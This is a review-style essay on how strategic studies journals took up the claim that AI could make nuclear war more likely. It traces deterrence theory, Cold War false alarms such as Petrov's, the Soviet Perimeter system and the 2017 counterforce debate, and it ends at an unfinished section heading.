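# AI and nuclear escalation in strategic studies journals: how the argument was accepted and how it has aged

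## What deterrence theory already said about striking first

Since about 2017, scholars have argued in strategic studies journals that artificial intelligence (AI) could make nuclear war more likely. Software that analyzes satellite images and sonar recordings might find nuclear missiles that depend on concealment to survive. Faster weapons and faster analysis might leave leaders less time to decide whether an attack is real. Giving machines part of the work of warning and command might weaken the human judgment that can keep a false alarm from leading to a launch.

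These writers could already explain why this would be dangerous, using a theory that American strategists had worked out between 1958 and 1960, much of it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then served mainly the US Air Force. The strategists asked how two governments that both want to avoid nuclear war might still start one. Much of the answer depends on whether each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack.

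### The ability to strike back

Many politicians and commentators of the 1950s believed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other more or less automatically. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked this belief and the habit of counting weapons that went with it. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression folly, even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would probably never take off. Even if the Air Force spread them over ten heavily sheltered sites, he estimated, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

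On this view, deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It has to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters.

Most of the later worry about AI concerns survival and the decision to retaliate. Two kinds of weapon survive mainly because the enemy cannot find them. Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles, and that move and hide. Ballistic-missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter thought concealed, moving platforms were good at surviving but saw severe problems in getting orders to them, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the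 communication centres. The people, sensors, computers and communications that do this work are now called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or nuclear command and control for short.

Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reasoned that a weapon that can only kill civilians gives its owner no motive to shoot first, because shooting first would not disarm anyone. Accurate weapons that can destroy missiles and bombers do give such a motive. Schelling therefore thought Americans should be glad to see missile submarines on both sides, and perhaps should not even want their country to be the only one that had them.

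### A model of the temptation

A few lines of algebra show how vulnerable weapons create a motive to attack. Suppose a state in a crisis can either strike or wait. Striking first costs it *a*, because some enemy weapons survive and hit back. Waiting costs nothing if peace holds, and *b* if the enemy strikes first. Let *p* be the state's own estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting then costs *p* × *b* on average, while striking costs *a*. So a state that compares only these costs will strike when

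*p* > *a*/*b*.

Suppose the harm a state suffers from being attacked first, *b*, is 100. If the enemy's missiles are well hidden, a first strike destroys few of them, and the harm from retaliation, *a*, is almost as great, say 90. The state will then strike first only if it thinks an attack on itself is more than 90 per cent likely. If the enemy's missiles become easy to find, a first strike destroys most of them and *a* falls to, say, 40. The threshold for striking drops to 40 per cent, even though neither government has become more aggressive or built another bomb. When Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors were exposing hidden missiles, they were in effect describing a fall in *a*.

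The ratio comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), which calls it the "critical risk". Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used it to criticise a plan to station unprotected American missiles in Europe. A Soviet first strike could easily destroy them, so they would hardly raise the Soviet *a*. But they would do great damage if the Americans fired first, which would raise the Soviet *b*. If *a* stayed at 90 and *b* rose from 100 to 150, the Soviet threshold would fall from 90 to 60 per cent, so the additional American missiles would have made a Soviet attack easier to justify.

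Ellsberg's version also allows for a painful peace, such as when the state is losing a conventional war. If *c* is the harm the state suffers in that peace, the threshold becomes (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). With *a* at 40, *b* at 100 and *c* at 20, it is only 25 per cent. Politics affects *c* and, even more, *p*, which limits how much the argument can attribute to any technology. Ellsberg thought the scheme was at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and nobody can measure *a* or *b* directly.

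### How fear feeds on fear

The model takes *p* as given. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked where it comes from, and whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war. He gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

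Schelling's mathematics showed that a small initial suspicion need not grow with every turn of this reasoning. He set the value of peace at 1, of a successful surprise attack at 0.5, of suffering one at −0.5, and of a simultaneous attack at 0. He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness, error or a hidden preference for war. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, mutual restraint is worth 0.64 to each and a surprise attack only 0.4, so both hold back and the danger does not grow. If the chance is 80 per cent, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. When both sides' chances are below 50 per cent, their fear of each other's fear adds nothing to the danger, but war is certain if either side's chance is above that level.

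Schelling argued that danger could build up gradually through warning systems. Such a system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid will usually accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its opponent then faces a greater risk of attack and adjusts its own system in the same direction. Both would be safer if they tolerated fewer false alarms, but the settings that matter are rules about how long to wait and how sure to be, which an inspector cannot see. Schelling added that better equipment would not reliably solve the problem, because some improvements in warning would lead each side to tolerate more false alarms.

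That last point usually gets too little attention in discussions of AI. It implies that even an accurate warning algorithm could do harm, depending on how governments change their rules once they have it.

### Crises and arms races

Strategists summarise all this as "stability". Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to attack first or escalate once a crisis has begun. In the model, it means *a*/*b* is high on both sides. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to answer a rival's weapons programme with a larger one. Cameron (2025), writing about arms control at the end of the Cold War, describes the traditional view that treaties should promote both kinds of stability by keeping each superpower vulnerable to devastating retaliation.

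Fewer weapons do not always mean less danger. Schelling imagined a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter attack, facing an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the enemy must fire about 200 to reduce it to 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy must fire about 800, and if it starts with 800, about 2,400. Larger arsenals on both sides can therefore make a first strike harder and a small secret build-up less important. Schelling warned that the example was too simple to justify arms races.

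James Acton, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, treats both kinds of instability as the same reaction at different speeds. A state that fears for its weapons can use them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over several years. He gives the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that American officials had studied a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. Acton thinks this partly explains the decision to send Soviet missiles to Cuba. If he is right, a threat to hidden forces could do harm long before any crisis in which someone might exploit it.

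### Mistakes, delegation and trust in machines

Inadvertent escalation is escalation caused by a deliberate act that the other side sees as more threatening than intended. Many satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state might attack one to win a conventional battle, and its opponent might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* treats this as a particular danger early in a war.

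A state that doubts its forces would survive can also change how it launches them. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike when sensors report an attack, before it lands. Predelegation means giving launch authority in advance to lower commanders or to an automatic procedure, so that killing the leadership does not prevent retaliation. Both raise the enemy's *a* and in that sense strengthen deterrence. But launch on warning makes a sensor error potentially fatal, and predelegation puts the decision in more hands.

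Wohlstetter had already described this trade-off in 1958. He wrote that alertness, dispersal and mobility make a deliberate attack less attractive but an accidental war more likely. He admired the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure because it eased the trade-off. Under it, bombers took off on an uncertain warning and turned back unless they received a further order. Ballistic missiles can't follow this procedure because nobody can reliably recall them after launch.

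Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. The concept comes from research on how people work with machines, not from deterrence theory. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the same roundtable, points out that the habit does little harm when a calculator splits a restaurant bill but could do great harm when an algorithm trained on too little data reports a missile launch. In the model, the officer's *p* is then whatever the screen displays.

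### What "strategic stability" covers

Scholars writing about AI and nuclear weapons nearly always ask how the technology will affect "strategic stability", but they disagree about what the phrase covers. At its core, it means that no nuclear-armed rival gains by striking first. Acton reports three usages identified by Edward Warner, an American arms control negotiator. The narrowest combines crisis stability with arms-race stability. A broader one means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest means peaceful relations across a region or the world. Acton prefers a definition narrower than all three, which counts only changes in a state's forces, including their use, that come from fear of an opponent's nuclear first strike.

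Governments also define strategic stability differently. Acton finds that American officials use the narrow sense fairly consistently, while Russian officials have stretched the term to cover imbalances in conventional forces. Some Chinese writers doubt that it applies to relations between China and the United States, because they think it requires a rough balance of power. Gerson traces the idea to the 1950s, whereas Arbatov (2022), in *Updating the concept of strategic stability*, traces it to the arms reduction talks of the late 1980s. Those talks produced an official formula in the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), which committed both governments to seek agreements that "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike".

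The confusion has carried over into the debate on AI. The *Introduction* to the 2026 roundtable defines strategic stability as the absence of any rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Horowitz's definition covers pressure to start or escalate any war that nobody has deliberately chosen. A drone accident that set off a purely conventional war would count against stability under Horowitz's definition but could leave it intact under the *Introduction*'s.

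A deeper objection, made by Gavin (2026) in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, is that military pressures of the kind Schelling feared have rarely been the main cause of modern wars. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the US Navy tactically, but it followed American demands that both governments knew made war very likely. Most historians now see the First World War as the product of political choices, with railway timetables and mobilisation plans playing a lesser role. Gavin also notes that Schelling feared instability but proposed exploiting it. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised President Kennedy that the purpose of any nuclear use should be to raise the risk facing the Soviet Union.

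Acton defends the theory as a claim that nobody should feel pushed to shoot first out of fear once a quarrel has become severe, and never a claim that weapons alone cause wars. This defence preserves the logic but leaves the size of the effect unknown. No state has ever used nuclear weapons because it feared an imminent nuclear attack, so nobody has observed the threshold *a*/*b* at work. Every later claim that AI lowers the threshold therefore lacks this evidence too.

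### The journals

The argument about AI appeared mainly in five journals. *International Security*, which Harvard's Belfer Center edits, uses anonymous peer review, in which unnamed outside scholars assess a manuscript before the editors accept it. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* also uses anonymous referees and devotes much of its space to military history. The *Texas National Security Review*, which the University of Texas at Austin launched in 2017 with the website War on the Rocks, uses anonymous review for its research articles but not for everything it prints. *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, which the US Air Force's Air University published until 2021, was peer-reviewed and had many officers and officials among its readers. *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, mixes longer articles with commentary for a policy audience, so publication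 there is weaker evidence that anonymous referees examined a claim.

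## Computers and nuclear war before machine learning, 1960s to 1980s

Computers were giving false warnings of nuclear attack more than half a century before these journals took up AI. On 5 October 1960 the warning system at NORAD, the North American air defence command, indicated with 99.9 per cent certainty that Soviet missiles were attacking the United States in force. A radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, classes this as an error in the specification, the description of what a system should do in each situation. No part had broken, but nobody had considered that the radar might detect the moon.

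The idea of a machine that decides to retaliate is just as old. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote in 1960 about "doomsday machines", computers programmed to recognise an unacceptable provocation and respond to it. Geist and Lohn (2018) point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that Kahn meant them as an example of how not to conduct nuclear strategy. Novelists and film-makers still took up the idea.

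### The American false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a NORAD computer ran a test tape of a simulated attack while mistakenly connected to the live warning system. Ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert.

On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more, then a wave of land-based missiles. The crews of about 100 B-52 bombers went to their aircraft with orders to start the engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages that looked like attack warnings, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles. When a single chip in a communications computer failed, random digits replaced the zero, and the system had no error check to catch them.

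Duty officers at three command posts conferred and cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. NORAD had no sign of an attack, the displays followed no logical pattern, and the posts were receiving different information. John Borrie, in a chapter of SIPRI's *The impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019), gives a more dramatic account, in which NORAD telephoned President Carter's national security adviser to report 220 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. His account is hard to reconcile with the Senate report that Borning relied on, in which NORAD saw no attack and the officers never reached the stage of alert that involves the president.

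Borning agreed with most reviewers that the United States had come nowhere near launching. He was less confident about a crisis, when officers would be slower to blame the computer. In Ellsberg's terms, they would start with a higher *p*, and the same false warning might raise it past the threshold. Borning also adopted an idea from Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear command, that the two countries' forces formed one interacting system because each side's precautions could look to the other like preparations for attack. When reporters asked a Pentagon official in 1980 whether a false alert could set off a chain of such responses, he said he was going to duck the question.

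### Petrov's decision

The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union in September 1983. Oko, a network of early-warning satellites designed to detect the heat of missile engines, reported five intercontinental missiles on their way from the United States. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether the warning was real.

According to Borrie, Petrov asked himself why the United States would attack with only five missiles when it must know that Soviet retaliation would be massive. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, add that the early-warning radars had not picked up any missiles. Instead of reporting an attack, Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, as the "missile plumes" were reflections off clouds.

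The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it might seem. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and by Borning's figures radar might not detect it until about halfway. Even in a real attack, an officer would see nothing on radar for much of that time, and the Soviet network had thinner coverage than the American one. Petrov's judgement therefore depended heavily on the number of missiles reported. A five-missile strike would have left almost the whole Soviet arsenal available for retaliation, so no attacker who understood second-strike capability would have tried it. In effect he checked the computer against deterrence theory, and the same reasoning would have supported believing a report of 500 missiles.

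### Perimeter, or the Dead Hand

Soviet leaders also feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. President Reagan's plan for a missile defence increased this fear, since the defence might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived such a strike. They responded with a partly automatic retaliation system, which Borrie says came into service in 1985.

By his account, the leadership would first send a preliminary command that made the forces ready to accept a launch order. The system would then use seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them, it would test the communication links to the leadership, and if those were dead, launch authority would pass to whichever officers were on duty in a deep bunker. They could then fire rockets that broadcast launch orders by radio to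 missile silos, submarines and bombers. Depp and Scharre describe the test of the links as a fixed wait for a signal from senior commanders.

The system predelegated launch authority, with sensors determining when the delegation took effect. It was meant to let leaders wait, since a leader who trusted it did not have to launch on warning. Retaliation would follow even if he died while deciding. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter Washington.

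Three accounts disagree about what the Soviet Union built, but much of the disagreement is over names, because all three describe a system that left the final step to humans. Borrie uses "Dead Hand" for the whole semi-automatic system and "Perimeter" only for the signal rockets it could use. Geist and Lohn use "Dead Hand" for a fully automatic version that Soviet planners apparently considered and rejected in favour of Perimeter. Depp and Scharre call the whole system Perimeter.

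It is harder to know whether the duty officers would have exercised any judgement. The journalist David Hoffman, whom Borrie quotes, calls them "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system". They would have drilled repeatedly on a checklist, and by the time they needed it they would have had no leadership to consult. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said much the same about his own country's missile crews. The United States also had emergency signal rockets but, fearing an accident, never built them into a system like Dead Hand.

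Depp and Scharre report that senior Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and spoke of improvements to it in 2018. Geist and Lohn cite Russian media accounts that it now uses some kind of AI, which could mean almost anything. The 1980s version followed simple if–then rules, and Borrie compares it to an automated telephone exchange.

### AI as a targeting tool

The United States, meanwhile, looked to AI for help in destroying Soviet missiles. By the 1980s the Soviet Union was putting intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers, and a war plan drawn up months in advance is little use against a launcher that has since moved. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a research project of the late 1980s, tried to shorten the planning time. Its designers wanted expert systems, programs that apply if–then rules taken from human specialists, to turn reconnaissance data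 into nuclear targeting plans. The software would not have controlled any weapon, and crews in B-2 bombers would have carried out the plans.

Geist and Lohn judge that the experiment and the other systems planned around it would have severely challenged the survival of the Soviet arsenal if they had worked. It is doubtful that they would have, because a planning program can only use what the sensors find, and the AI of the time rarely performed well outside laboratory demonstrations. Still, this was an attempt to use AI to lower the *a* of Ellsberg's model, thirty years before scholars warned of the possibility.

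Military hopes for AI went well beyond this project. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a five-year, $600 million Strategic Computing Initiative to develop a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system that could suggest courses of action and send out orders. These applications were part of what alarmed critics, but Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that officials put them at the centre of the proposal because they thought Washington would not pay for the computing research on its own.

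### What computer scientists published

The critics were mostly computer scientists who published mostly for one another and for the peace movement. Borning, who taught at the University of Washington, gave an early version of his paper to the 1984 congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Another version appeared in the magazine *Computers and People* in 1985, and the fullest appeared in February 1987 in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly of the Association for Computing Machinery.

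Borning accepted that engineers could prevent a repeat of June 1980 with better hardware and error checks. His case rested on two problems that they could not solve. The first was specification. A mathematical proof that a program is correct shows only that it matches its specification, so even a flawless proof would not have stopped the warning system from mistaking the moon for an attack. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) wrote about the limits of such proofs for the same physicians' organisation. The second problem was testing. Engineers learn to trust a complex system by watching it in real use, and nobody could safely rehearse a crisis with both superpowers on high alert.

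AI made both problems worse. Expert systems would probably give useful answers only in situations their designers had foreseen. Borning called the AI of the time "notoriously lacking in common sense" because it would typically give no sign that it had passed the limits of its competence. Commanders also wanted software to merge data from many sensors into one picture, because there was too much for people to merge by hand. The volume of data would also leave people less and less time to check the result.

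Borning's extreme case was the missile defence that Reagan proposed in 1983. It would need between 6 and 10 million lines of code and would have to act within about 90 seconds of a launch. The general in charge suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis, which Borning thought was the worst possible time for an accidental activation. Depp and Scharre recall that Congress passed a law in the 1980s requiring a human decision before such a system could act.

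Borning disagreed most sharply with the physicist Richard Garwin, who had proposed a way to launch under attack if American submarines became vulnerable. The United States would fire about 50 unarmed missiles on a signal from satellites, then arm them in flight by coded command. Garwin calculated that even if a thousand stray signals a minute reached the missiles, the risk of one matching the code by chance would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought Garwin had calculated the wrong risk. Garwin's plan relied on one kind of sensor where existing procedure required two, and the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming without knowing that they were unarmed.

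In the winter of 1979–80, the strategic studies journal *International Security* published Garwin's case for launching on computer warnings. A detailed reply appeared in a computing monthly.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, took a broader view of AI the same year in *Arms and artificial intelligence* (Din, 1987), published by Oxford University Press with contributors from six countries. SIPRI called the book the first attempt at a broad overview of machine intelligence and international security. The book contained more than warnings. Alongside chapters on the automated battlefield and missile defence software, it included work by three Soviet authors on AI and disarmament, a chapter on computers in treaty verification, and an expert system for nuclear arms control that Din had built.

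Other pieces appeared further from the academic mainstream. Virginia Schaefer wrote about the computer errors in "Launch On Warning", for the activist magazine *Science for the People*. Cliff Johnson's "Can a Computer Declare War?" appeared in the second issue of the electronic newsletter RISKS Forum (1985). Johnson also sued the secretary of defense over launch on warning.

None of these warnings about computers and AI appeared in a strategic studies journal, though strategists knew the underlying problem. Bracken and Blair published books on the fragility of nuclear command, and Desmond Ball wrote a 1981 paper for the institute that publishes *Survival* on whether anyone could control a nuclear war. In 1983 the *Journal of Peace Research*, from a neighbouring field, printed an article by B. Bereanu on the "self-activation" of the world's nuclear weapons. Strategists and those warning about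 computers also met at a disarmament conference in Italy. The programme in ISODARCO's *Castiglioncello (Livorno) 1987 (USPID)* lists Din's paper on information technology between papers by Bracken and Ball.

### Why it lapsed, and what later authors took from it

The discussion of AI seems to have faded because the Cold War ended, and with it the fear of a Soviet first strike, and because AI disappointed its sponsors. Geist and Lohn describe periods of scarce funding, known in the field as "AI winters". This explanation fits the timing, but it is an inference. The technology itself remained in use. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that nuclear operations had used rule-based AI for decades. Scholars also continued to study nuclear accidents, and Scott Sagan and Blair both published major books on them in 1993.

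Later writers on AI took their cases from this period, and Petrov and Perimeter became standard examples. In *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND's announcement of Geist and Lohn's report, Geist cited the targeting experiment as evidence that the link between AI and nuclear war "is not new". Borning did not have the Petrov case. He tried to find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed but could not, so he pointed instead to the Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in the same month as Petrov's alarm.

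Some of the later vocabulary was already in use in the 1980s. In 1987 Borning used two terms from the sociologist Charles Perrow, "tightly coupled" systems and "normal accidents", which are accidents that complexity makes almost unavoidable. His article does not mention automation bias, the tendency Horowitz and colleagues worry will lead people to surrender their judgement to the machine. That worry changes the argument, because Borning counted on human judgement as the safeguard and feared that haste and fright would weaken it.

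Ideas from the 1980s reached later authors mainly through scholars of nuclear command. Borrie cites Perrow, Sagan, Blair and Bracken, but not Borning. He cites Bracken's chapter in *Breakthrough*, a 1988 collection by Soviet and Western scholars that also includes Borning's chapter on computer failure and nuclear war.

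## Better sensors and the hunt for hidden missiles, 2015 to 2017

Strategists took up computers again in the 2010s, worried about machines that worked well rather than the faulty ones that had concerned computer scientists in the 1980s. In the spring of 2017 Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College published *The New Era of Counterforce* in *International Security*. They argued that computers had made missiles so accurate, and sensors so capable, that governments could no longer assume their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Later articles on AI and nuclear war cite the paper as their foundation.

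States protect nuclear weapons in three ways. They can harden them, for instance by putting missiles in reinforced underground silos. They can conceal them, usually by keeping them on the move. Or they can build so many, of such different kinds, that some will survive any attack. Lieber and Press argued that accuracy was defeating hardening and remote sensing was eroding concealment. Arms reductions since the Cold War had already weakened the third method.

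Lieber and Press also sought to explain why the superpowers kept competing for allies, territory and bigger arsenals. Many scholars held that rivals have little reason to do so once both can retaliate. Lieber and Press argued that nuclear stalemate is reversible. A force that is safe today may be exposed in twenty years, so a prudent government keeps competing.

### Accuracy against silos

Destroying a hardened silo requires a nuclear explosion very close to it. Lieber and Press estimated in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief drawn from their article, that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of doing so in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Submarine warheads, which had been useful mainly against cities, could now threaten missiles in silos.

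Land-based missiles started with a higher chance of destroying their targets. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, restates the calculation, assuming that two American warheads, each with the force of 335,000 tons of TNT, attack a Russian silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. In 1985 half of such warheads would have landed within 183 metres of the target, and the pair had a 79 per cent chance of destroying it. Better guidance has cut that distance to about 120 metres and raised the chance to 96 per cent.

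An attack that destroyed 96 per cent of 200 silos would still leave about eight missiles to retaliate. Whether an attacker could destroy those too depends largely on fratricide, in which the explosion of one warhead destroys or deflects the next. Fratricide used to limit attackers to two missile warheads per silo, but Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy has largely removed the problem. Missiles that fail in flight don't explode near the target, and warheads that arrive destroy the silo, so almost no warheads now miss and explode where they could interfere with the next one.

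If warheads fail independently, a pair with a 96 per cent chance of success consists of two warheads with an 80 per cent chance each. An attack on 200 silos, the number in the policy brief, would then work out like this:

| Attack | Chance of destroying a given silo | Silos expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two warheads each, 1985 accuracy | 79% | 42 | practically zero |
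| Two warheads each, improved accuracy | 96% | 8 | 0.03% |
| Three warheads each, improved accuracy | 99.2% | 1.6 | 20% |
| Four warheads each, improved accuracy | 99.84% | 0.3 | 73% |

The attacker has a realistic chance of destroying everything only with three or four warheads per target, which means 600 to 800 warheads for the silos alone. The calculation also assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive, but a defender that launches on warning would already have fired them.

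Greater accuracy can also reduce the number of civilians an attack would kill. The destructive radius of a nuclear weapon grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so an attacker who halves the miss distance can use a weapon one-eighth as powerful. An accurate weapon can also destroy a silo by exploding in the air, which produces little or no fallout. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thought this would make a first strike considerably more attractive in a crisis. Ellsberg's model leaves out any reluctance to kill millions of foreigners, so this effect would add to the danger from a lower threshold for striking first.

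Readers of Lieber and Press's earlier work already knew this argument. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) recall that ten years earlier they had applied standard Cold War models to an American strike on Russia and found that it could destroy even Russia's arsenal. The obvious gap in the argument was weapons whose location the attacker does not know.

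### Sensors against mobile forces

The second half of the 2017 article tried to fill the gap. Drones, underwater vehicles and unattended ground sensors now supplement satellites and manned aircraft. They pick up more kinds of signal and send what they collect to commanders much faster. Many can also watch a place continuously, while a a passing satellite sees it only briefly. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press thought the United States would do much better with 2017 equipment, though they granted that finding mobile forces remained a major challenge.

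Their main test case was North Korea. They used maps and terrain data to work out how much of the country's road network remote sensors could cover. Ludvik found the analysis impressive but pointed to a footnote where they concede that the results do not carry over to countries as large as Russia or China. They had no current data on submarines, because navies keep secret how noisy their own boats are and how well they can hear others, so they relied on the United States' Cold War record against Soviet submarines.

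In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green had reconstructed much of that history for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, which gave them a prize for it. They argued that outside experts had repeatedly declared some class of Soviet weapon impossible to find while American intelligence was finding it. In the 1950s even Wohlstetter worried that the United States did not know where Soviet airfields were. By then the Air Force had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had built target lists from their answers. Spy planes and then satellites supplied the rest of the information.

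Submarines seemed harder to find. Sound bends back and forth within a layer of the deep ocean and can travel a very long way through it without losing much clarity. The US Navy used this to detect Soviet submarines from hundreds of miles away with microphones on the seabed. The microphones gave only a rough position, so an American attack submarine or patrol aircraft then went to find the boat, and sometimes followed it for its entire patrol. Early Soviet missile submarines were easier to find because their missiles had a short range, and they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach their targets. Trailing was so common that American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times in 1970.

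Within a few years, the Soviet Union responded with Delta-class submarines, introduced in the 1970s, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. There the Soviet fleet could protect the submarines, and the seabed microphones worked badly. The US Navy responded with ships towing long listening arrays, portable sensor networks and, reportedly, taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that he knew where every Soviet boat was. Evidence for this later period comes largely from such recollections, since most of the files remain secret.

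The record on mobile land-based missiles is even thinner. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, in 1985, and in July of that year President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to make such weapons targetable. The missile and launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle and guards, and the crews talked to one another and to headquarters by radio. Satellites could locate a transmission only to within several kilometres, but reading the messages could reveal the missile's exact position if a crew reported reaching a numbered site that analysts had already located. Long and Green inferred that the United States had some success with this method. Their evidence was a Russian officer's account and a declassified history from which the censor had removed two pages on the subject.

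Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admired the research but predicted that critics would object to how often Long and Green wrote "likely", "could have" and "suggestive". That objection would have been fair in the case of mobile missiles. But Long and Green claimed that American intelligence was much better than experts believed, and explicitly took no position on whether a first strike would have worked in any given year.

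Long and Green also had to deal with the Gulf War, the standard evidence that mobile missiles are safe from attack. American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green answered that nobody had spent years mapping where the Scuds hid, and that the crews had communicated by landline and courier, which a state would hesitate to rely on for nuclear forces. A modern intercontinental missile is also more than twice as heavy as a Scud, and so harder to move and hide. Finally, a pilot with conventional bombs has to find the launcher itself, whereas a nuclear strike requires only its approximate location. This last reply is physically sound, but it means the improvement over 1991 comes partly from being willing to use nuclear weapons.

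### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly everything. Suppose it finds and destroys each mobile launcher with a probability of 0.95, and that success against one launcher does not affect its chances against another. The probability of destroying all of *n* launchers is then 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

*P*(all destroyed) = 0.95ⁿ.

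If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all of them is about 36 per cent for 20 launchers and about 0.6 per cent for 100. On average, five of the 100 survive. To have even odds of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.3 per cent against each.

Real programmes have had much lower goals. According to the declassified history that Long and Green cite, Reagan's order required the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile missiles. At a success rate of 75 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying all of even 20 launchers is 0.3 per cent. A force with that success rate could reduce the damage its country suffered, but it would have almost no chance of preventing all retaliation.

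The calculation makes large mobile forces look very safe because it treats the launchers as independent. Launchers in the same force share codes, radios, roads and habits, so one breakthrough could expose them all. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has broken the codes, and that it destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.999 if it has and 0.901 if it has not. The average probability is still 0.95, so five launchers in 100 still survive on average. Yet the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6 per cent to about 45 per cent, because an attacker that has broken the codes has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher.

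An attacker would normally know whether it could read the codes. If it could, it would put its chance of complete success at about 90 per cent. The owner of the launchers would still put that chance at 0.6 per cent or, if it suspected a leak, would not know what to believe. Soviet leaders were partly in this position with their submarines until a spy ring inside the US Navy told them how closely the Americans were following them.

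The same dependence can protect the defender. Long and Green repeat a report that American intelligence once found a flaw that would have let it block Moscow's orders to its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the flaw. A change of codes can end a breakthrough overnight, and a decoy that fools a sensor once may fool it repeatedly. An attacker relying on such an advantage would risk retaliation against its cities, because the advantage might have disappeared just before the strike.

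### The replies of 2017

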